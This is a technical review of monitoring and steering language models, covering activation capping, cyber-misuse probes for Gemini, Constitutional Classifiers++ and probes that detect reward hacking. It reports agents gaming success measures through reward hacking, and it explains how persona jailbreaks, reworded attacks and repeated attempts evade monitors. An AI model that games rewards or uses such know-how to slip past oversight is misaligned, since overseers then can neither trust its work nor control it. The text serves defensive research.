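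Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) found in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* that constant steering deteriorated in this way. They steered Qwen3-8B towards five AxBench concepts in 20-turn conversations, with 30 conversations per method, and kept the cache throughout. Their remedy, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), changes the steering vector and leaves the cache alone. It takes the difference between the target concept's average activation and the average over all concepts, then keeps only the part in directions where the target concept's activations vary much more than those of other concepts. This is meant to remove accidental content, such as a topic or writing style shared by the training examples.

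The table gives the percentage of acceptable replies, averaged over the first three turns and then over the last three.

| Method | Expresses the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| CCS | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |

With difference-in-means steering, the model kept expressing the concept about as often but fell into repetitive loops. CCS was far more durable, though it also lost fluency. Its final lead over the system prompt is uncertain, because 30 conversations on five concepts are too few to reliably establish a difference of nine points. The prompt also appeared only at the start, and a developer could repeat it.

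These results don't prove that the cache caused the decline, because the steered replies also remain in the conversation as text, and a model tends to continue its own repetitive writing. To separate the two possible causes, researchers could recompute the cache from the same text without steering and see whether the next reply improves. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, in *Don't Lose Focus*, offer another explanation for steering's damage. They argue that steering disturbs the matching that directs attention, so the model attends to less relevant tokens.

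Other teams steer through the key-value cache. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes editing the stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt, instead of intervening at every token. *Memory Inception* (2026) tested a different cache-based method on dialogues in which the guidance changed partway through. The method followed the new guidance better (0.816) than a prompt (0.438) or a constant vector (0.526) did, but it scored lower on reasoning (7.75, against 8.54 for the prompt and 8.44 for the vector).

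Capping should be less prone to accumulation than a constant vector because it measures the projection first and adds nothing if earlier tokens have already raised it to the threshold. How much this helps will remain uncertain until someone tests capping over many turns with and without a clean cache.

### Serving a capped model

Activation capping takes very little computation. Each activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers, so capping 16 layers takes roughly half a million operations per token, compared with about 140 billion for the model. Herbster and colleagues measured 60.9 milliseconds per token without steering and 60.6 to 61.3 with it. However, they edited one layer and served one conversation at a time, while a commercial service processes many conversations together using heavily optimised software. That software has to allow edits in the middle of the model without slowing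 down.

Capping also complicates prompt caching, in which providers process a shared system prompt once and reuse its keys and values for many users. Lu and colleagues cap every token, including those in the prompt, so a provider would need a separate cached copy for capped conversations. Steering only the reply would avoid this but might not work as well. In Herbster and colleagues' honesty test, limiting constant steering to the reply reduced the score from 75 to 38.

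A developer would also have to repeat the calibration for each new model. Lu and colleagues' procedure requires more than 330,000 answers to compute the role vectors, then a search over layers and thresholds. A smaller set of roles might be enough.

### Gaps in the evidence

Lu and colleagues report capping results only for Qwen and Llama, although they found the axis in Gemma too. They switched off Qwen's reasoning mode and note that none of their models was a frontier model. Many current assistants reason at length before they reply, and it is unclear whether capping should apply to that reasoning.

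The main evaluation compares activation capping with the uncapped model. A developer should also compare capping with a system prompt that describes the Assistant's character and is repeated every few turns.

The benchmarks mostly cover general specificity. A test of control specificity could ask the capped model to play a pirate in a game or write a poem in a bitter voice. These requests legitimately require the model to move away from the Assistant, and capping might make the results bland. In the case study with the illegal broker, the capped model still played the role while declining to give harmful advice, which is promising but comes from only one conversation.

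The jailbreaks came from a fixed collection, and all of them worked by changing the model's persona. An attacker who knew about capping could look for requests that get harmful help from the model while it still acts as the Assistant. Movement along the axis can also accompany a change in behaviour without causing it. *Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned models to hold particular views about the social world, and the models moved away from the Assistant end. Capping with the released Qwen settings did not change how strongly the models endorsed those views.

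No real users took part in Lu and colleagues' drift experiments. The public can try capping in a research demonstration on Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026) page, which runs the default and capped versions of Llama 3.3 70B side by side. Lu and colleagues list production use as an open challenge, and neither they nor Anthropic reports using capping in a product.

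## From experiment to production: the case of misuse probes

Activation capping remains a research demonstration, but Google runs misuse probes on the public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments that informed this deployment. A probe only reads activations, so it can't make the model worse at arithmetic or alter its character. Reviewers instead need to ask how often the probe is wrong, on which inputs, and what happens when it is.

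### The task

The team at Google DeepMind wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models trained to refuse such requests still answer some of them, so developers add a separate monitor. This monitor can be a second language model that reads every request, but if it is about as capable as the first, it may double the cost. A probe instead reuses activations the first model has already computed. The probes in these experiments cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models they were compared with.

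Cyberattack misuse is hard for a monitor to detect because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. A student may want to know how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked, and a programmer may ask for a list of the weaknesses in some code. Kramár and colleagues call such harmless requests "hard negatives". They studied only users' messages to Gemini, not its replies.

### Keeping the test different from the training data

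Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on several kinds of input missing from training, whereas a random split of one dataset would have produced test inputs much like the training inputs. They chose each probe's threshold using the validation set.

| Kind of input | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless short questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
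| Harmless conversations about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary long inputs | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks that emerge over a conversation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacks inside long inputs | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks reworded by a language model | No | No | Yes |

Even where all three sets contain the same kind of input, the sources differ. The ordinary training traffic came from one Google product, and the ordinary validation and test traffic came from another. Of the requests from that second product, the validation set used only non-coding ones and the test set only coding ones.

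The long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team made them by combining a request with the contents of several code repositories. The team removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because their requests also appeared in the short training data, so a probe could have done well on them by recognising familiar requests.

### Weighing false alarms against missed attacks

To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of the error rates:

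weighted error = (sum of weight × error rate) / (sum of weights)

The weighted error gives false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard negatives 2. Suppose one threshold flags 0.2% of ordinary traffic and misses 15% of attacks, while a lower one flags 0.7% of ordinary traffic and misses 8% of attacks. Leaving out hard negatives, the weighted errors are (50 × 0.2 + 5 × 15)/55 = 1.55% and (50 × 0.7 + 5 × 8)/55 = 1.36%, so the team would pick the lower threshold.

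Ordinary traffic has the highest weight because attacks are very rare, so even a small false positive rate affects many people. The team accepted occasionally flagging a hard negative.

The weights apply to error rates, with one percentage point of false alarms counting as much as ten points of missed attacks. But if 100 of every million requests are attacks, one point of false alarms is about 10,000 harmless requests, and ten points of misses is 10 attacks. One missed attack then counts as much as roughly 1,000 false alarms. That is reasonable if a false alarm only triggers another automated check. A team that planned to refuse every flagged request would probably want a much higher weight on false alarms.

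Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 after seeing that the probes missed too many. They disclose the change and publish results for both weights, but they chose their final measure of success partly in response to earlier results.

### A failure that short tests would not reveal

The table shows the main error rates. The last three rows are language models that read each request and classify it.

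| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short | False alarms, ordinary long | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |
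| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25% | 0.74% | 8.58% | 6.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.20% | 0.25% | 16.01% | 13.42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.75% | 0.25% | 11.37% | 55.41% |

The mean linear probe looks usable on short inputs, though not very good. On long inputs it missed nearly every attack, and its false positive rate was low only because it hardly ever flagged anything.

A test on short inputs alone would have favoured the attention probe, even though it missed 88% of long attacks. With the team's weights, its error on ordinary short requests and short attacks is (50 × 0.3 + 5 × 9.98)/55, or about 1.2%, compared with 1.4% for the selected probe. The attention probe also did slightly better than the new design on a set of standard classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by subject, where the training and test data were similar.

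The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the mean linear probe would have missed 229, the selected probe 7 and Flash 14. The selected probe clearly improves on the linear probe, but a difference of seven attacks is too small to establish that it beats Flash on long inputs.

### Finding a short attack in a long input

A mean linear probe gives every token a score and averages the scores. Suppose an attack request has 100 tokens that score 8 each, every other token in the input scores −1, and the system flags any input with an average above 0. With 100 other tokens, the average is (800 − 100)/200 = 3.5, and the system flags the input. With 900,000 other tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, and the system does not flag it.

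An attention probe computes a weighted average and learns to give more weight to tokens that seem relevant. But even if each token of the attack gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, the 100 attack tokens still have only a tenth of the total weight. The score is then 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.1, which is just too low to flag the attack.

The remedy is to look for the most suspicious passage instead of averaging over the whole input. The selected probe, which the team calls a Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe, slides a window of ten tokens along the input. For the window that ends at token t, it computes

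window score = (sum of α_j v_j) / (sum of α_j)

where j runs over the ten tokens, v_j is the evidence of an attack at token j, and α_j is the weight that the probe gives it. The input's score is the highest window score. In the example above, a window inside the attack scores 8 however much code surrounds it.

Taking a maximum creates the opposite risk, because a long input offers many chances for a false alarm. If each of 900,000 windows independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold by accident, 59% of harmless long inputs would trigger an alarm. The linear probe that uses its highest moving average caught almost all long attacks but also flagged 13.55% of ordinary long inputs, and one design that takes the maximum over single tokens flagged 82.14%. The weighted average within each window seems to reduce false alarms by requiring high scores from several neighbouring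 tokens.

The team also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it found a probe that was about as good overall as the selected one and was also based on maximum scores. But the search used some long inputs to score candidates, so the probe's 4.76% miss rate on long attacks is weaker evidence of generalisation.

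The selected probe did less well on some other tests, missing 26.25% of attacks that emerge over a conversation, compared with 13.51% for Flash. Only 41 of its 3,175 training examples were attacks of this kind, which may be part of the reason. It flagged harmless security questions less often than Flash did (6.71% of the short ones, compared with 14.09%).

Kramár and colleagues also combine the nine test error rates into one score. Applying their stated weights to the published rates gives about 4.2% for the selected probe, but the paper reports 2.64%. A reviewer should therefore rely on the nine separate rates.

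### Random seeds and the cost of long training

Training starts from random numbers, so the same design and data can produce probes of different quality. The team trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the probe with the lowest weighted error on the validation set. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, though typically by 0.3. Changing the design mattered more. With median seeds, the best design had a test error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for the mean linear probe.

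Of the 100 seeds, the one that performed best on the test set was often much better than the one selected using the validation set. The validation set contained only short inputs, so it could not be used to tell which seeds would handle long ones. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might narrow this gap.

Adding long inputs to the training data, instead of designing a new probe, cut the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens do not fit in the chips' memory and the system must keep moving them in and out. A team might accept this for a single probe, but less readily if it tries thousands of designs or replaces its probes with every new model.

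The team chose this probe over simpler designs after comparing their results on the test set, which tends to understate the winner's error rates. The effect is probably small compared with a fall from 99% to 3%, but it could matter for the close comparisons with Flash.

### Consulting a language model when the probe is unsure

The team also combined the probe with a language model in a cascade with two thresholds. If the probe's score is below the lower threshold, Gemini answers as usual. If it is above the upper threshold, the system flags the request. If it falls between the two, Flash classifies the request.

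A cascade can make fewer errors than either of its parts. Suppose Flash misclassifies 20 of 1,000 requests and the probe misclassifies 26, including 18 of the 80 requests with the least certain probe scores. If Flash classifies those 80 instead and gets 72 right, the cascade makes 8 errors there and 8 elsewhere, for a total of 16. This improvement depends on the probe being reliable when its score is extreme.

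To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every request to Flash. They then move requests to the probe from both ends of the score range, at each step choosing those that add the least error per Flash call avoided. A system could also choose at random between two pairs of thresholds, but they advise against this for misuse because an attacker could resubmit a request until it got through by chance.

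The best cascade sent 8% of requests to Flash according to the main text, or about 3% according to an appendix. A cascade that cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower error than Flash alone. Sending more requests to Flash than the best cascade did made the results worse. But the confidence intervals overlap widely, and the team chose the best setting using the test data, so the gain in accuracy is not well supported, although the saving in cost is.

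### What a flag is worth

Google has not published how common attacks are, so suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is an attack. A million requests then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless requests. The selected probe misses 8.58% of short attacks and flags 0.7% of ordinary short requests:

attacks caught = 100 × (1 − 0.0858) ≈ 91

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.007 ≈ 7,000

Only about 1 alarm in 78 is real. A stricter threshold or a language model improves this, but not enough to change the picture.

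| Monitor | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 91 | 7,000 | 1.3% |
| Same design, missed attacks weighted 1 instead of 5 | 83 | 2,100 | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash on every request | 91 | 2,500 | 3.5% |

For half of the selected probe's alarms to be real, about 1 request in 130 would have to be an attack.

These numbers limit what the probe should be allowed to do by itself. If it refused every request it flagged, it would turn away about 77 harmless requests for each attack it stopped. Suspending accounts would be worse. If people spent five minutes reviewing each alarm, the alarms from a million requests would take them nearly 600 hours.

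A second automated check is much easier to justify, since it would run on only 0.7% of requests. Suppose Flash checked all 7,091 alarms, including the highest-scoring ones that the team's cascade flags directly. If its errors were independent of the probe's, about 84 attacks and 17 false alarms would remain, so about 83% of the remaining alarms would be real. But harmless requests that the probe wrongly flags are probably harder than average for Flash to classify too. If Flash wrongly flagged 10% of them, about 700 false alarms would remain, and only 11% of alarms would be real. A developer therefore has to measure the error rates of the whole cascade, since multiplying the error rates of its parts can be badly misleading.

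False alarms also affect some users more than others. A security analyst who asks 50 harmless questions a day would trigger the probe about three times a day at the 6.71% rate, while an ordinary user who sends as many requests would trigger it about once every three days. Several flags on one account are stronger evidence of an attack than a single flag, but a developer who acts on repeated flags has to make sure that doing so doesn't mainly punish people who defend computer systems.

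The 0.7% figure may be too high for Gemini's traffic as a whole, because the test requests were all about coding and so were closer to the probe's subject than typical requests. Kramár and colleagues do not report error rates from live use, identify which probe Google deployed, or explain what happens when a request is flagged.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has published figures from live traffic for a comparable system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which made it hard to deploy.

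That version judged the user's input and the model's reply separately. Some attacks look harmless in either one alone, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. The new classifier used 50% more compute. People who tried to break the system found roughly half as many serious weaknesses per query as before, although the new classifier's rate is based on only two cases.

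The first attempt to cut the cost was a cascade of two language models. A small model read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a large model that cost three times as much. If the large model costs 1 unit per exchange, the small one adds 1/3 for every exchange and the large one adds 0.1 on average. The small model therefore accounts for 0.33/0.43, or 77%, of the total, so most of the money goes on screening traffic that turns out to be harmless.

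A linear probe can do this screening with almost no extra compute. In the final system, a probe reads every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines the scores of a probe and a separate classifier. The combination was more robust than either one alone, apparently because they pick up different signals. The full system used about an eighth as much compute as the cascade of two language models and less than a fortieth as much as the single classifier. Like the Gemini team, Cunningham and colleagues found it useful to average scores over a short window of tokens, so that one odd token does not cause a whole exchange to be flagged.

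The system was tested in shadow deployment, meaning it ran on live traffic and its decisions were recorded but not acted on. It flagged 0.05% of traffic, or 500 exchanges per million. If 100 of every million exchanges were attacks, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct. The flag rate alone doesn't show how many flags were correct or how many attacks were missed. Comparing it with the Gemini probe's 0.7% is also misleading, because that rate comes from a single probe rather than a complete system, and the two were measured on different subjects and different traffic.

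### When the behaviour is common

The arithmetic changes if the behaviour is frequent. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has built probes for reward hacking, in which an AI agent games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks for agents. These are the company's own figures, and its broad definition includes copying a remembered solution when the instructions call for solving the problem afresh.

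Suppose a probe catches 90% of reward hacking attempts and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Among 1,000 attempts, half of them reward hacking, it would raise 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones. Its false positive rate is seven times that of the Gemini probe, yet 95% of its alarms are real. A developer could reasonably let it pause a training run or mark a task for repair, two of the uses Goodfire proposes. If better training made reward hacking rare, the same probe would be much less useful.

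Goodfire derived a direction from a difference in means over simple synthetic examples of code. To check what the direction represented, its researchers looked at the internet texts that activated it most and found passages about cheating and gaming a metric, which supports their label. Goodfire also claims that the probes catch cases missed by language models that read the agent's written reasoning, and generalise well beyond their training data. A reviewer would want the false positive rate on honest attempts at unfamiliar tasks, since a probe could also respond to an agent that merely mentions tests.

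### Turning activations into text

The natural language autoencoders that Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 are more open-ended than probes, which can find only what their developers trained them to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built each autoencoder from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation h into a written explanation. The other, cut off at the layer the activation came from, reads only the explanation and produces a reconstruction, ĥ. The researchers train both copies to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖², the same reconstruction error as in an SAE. An explanation that leaves out important information makes an accurate reconstruction harder. The trained autoencoders accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in activations.

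This training does not require the explanations to be true, or even readable. They stay readable largely because both copies first learn from ordinary summaries of text, and a penalty then discourages large changes. The explanations are usually right about the theme but often wrong about details. An explanation of a text about a dynasty, for example, might name a king the text never mentions. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

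The method is good for finding where to look. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations indicated that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. The researchers could confirm this by inspecting the data, but such a check is usually not possible when monitoring live traffic.

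A method that invents details is a poor basis for refusing a request automatically. Its explanations also take far more compute and time than a probe's score, because a full language model has to write them and a person or another model has to read them. The method therefore suits a later stage of a cascade better than a first screen. In December 2026 Lindsey gave two examples of why activation monitors are becoming more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

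### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test set underestimates the danger from people who change their requests in response to a monitor. The selected Gemini probe missed 2.41% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, but 42.46% of attacks that a language model had reworded. Flash missed 20.65% of the reworded attacks. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

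An attacker can improve the odds of success just by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of getting past the monitor and obtaining a harmful answer, ten attempts have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. In the Gemini experiments, repeating the first attempt worked better than letting an automated attacker learn from its failures. A monitor that treats each request separately does not take earlier failed attempts into account, so a developer has reason to track flags over time.

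Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++. None found a single method that obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence of robustness, but an earlier cascade without probes also survived the paid testing programme before experts working outside it broke the cascade with substantial effort and automated tools.

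Developers can automate some of this testing themselves. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company has built an automated system that attacks its own biological-weapons classifiers, and compared the results with those of outside participants in paid tests between April and September 2026. The goal was to match or exceed what all the participants found together, and Anthropic considers it met. A developer can also rerun an automated attacker whenever the monitor or the model changes.

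### Testing again after an update

A probe is fitted to one model's activations, so it may stop working if that model is trained further. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and a probe flags any input whose first number is above 2. It flags an attack with the activation (4, 1). After further training, the model might represent the same attack as (1, 4). The probe would then miss it, even though the model may handle the request just as well as before. A separate language model that checks the text would be unaffected.

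After a model update, a developer should therefore collect new activations, retrain the probe, choose the threshold again and repeat every test. This is fairly inexpensive for the Gemini probe because it reads a single layer, which let the team store the activations on disk and train on small machines, and because it needs no long inputs for training. A team that relied on long-context training would incur the 22-fold cost again with each update. Replacing the language model in the second stage of a cascade also requires new thresholds, because the requests worth sending to it may have changed.

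Tests can also go out of date while the model stays the same, for example if a new product brings in much longer conversations. Progress in AI may make them outdated more gradually. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

The developer cannot replace these tests by monitoring the number of flags. In the example with 100 attacks per million requests, the probe raises about 7,091 flags. If an update left the false positive rate unchanged but made the probe miss every attack, the number would fall to about 7,000. A drop of about 1% would be easy to mistake for an ordinary change in traffic, so the developer needs to run a set of labelled attacks through the system after each update.
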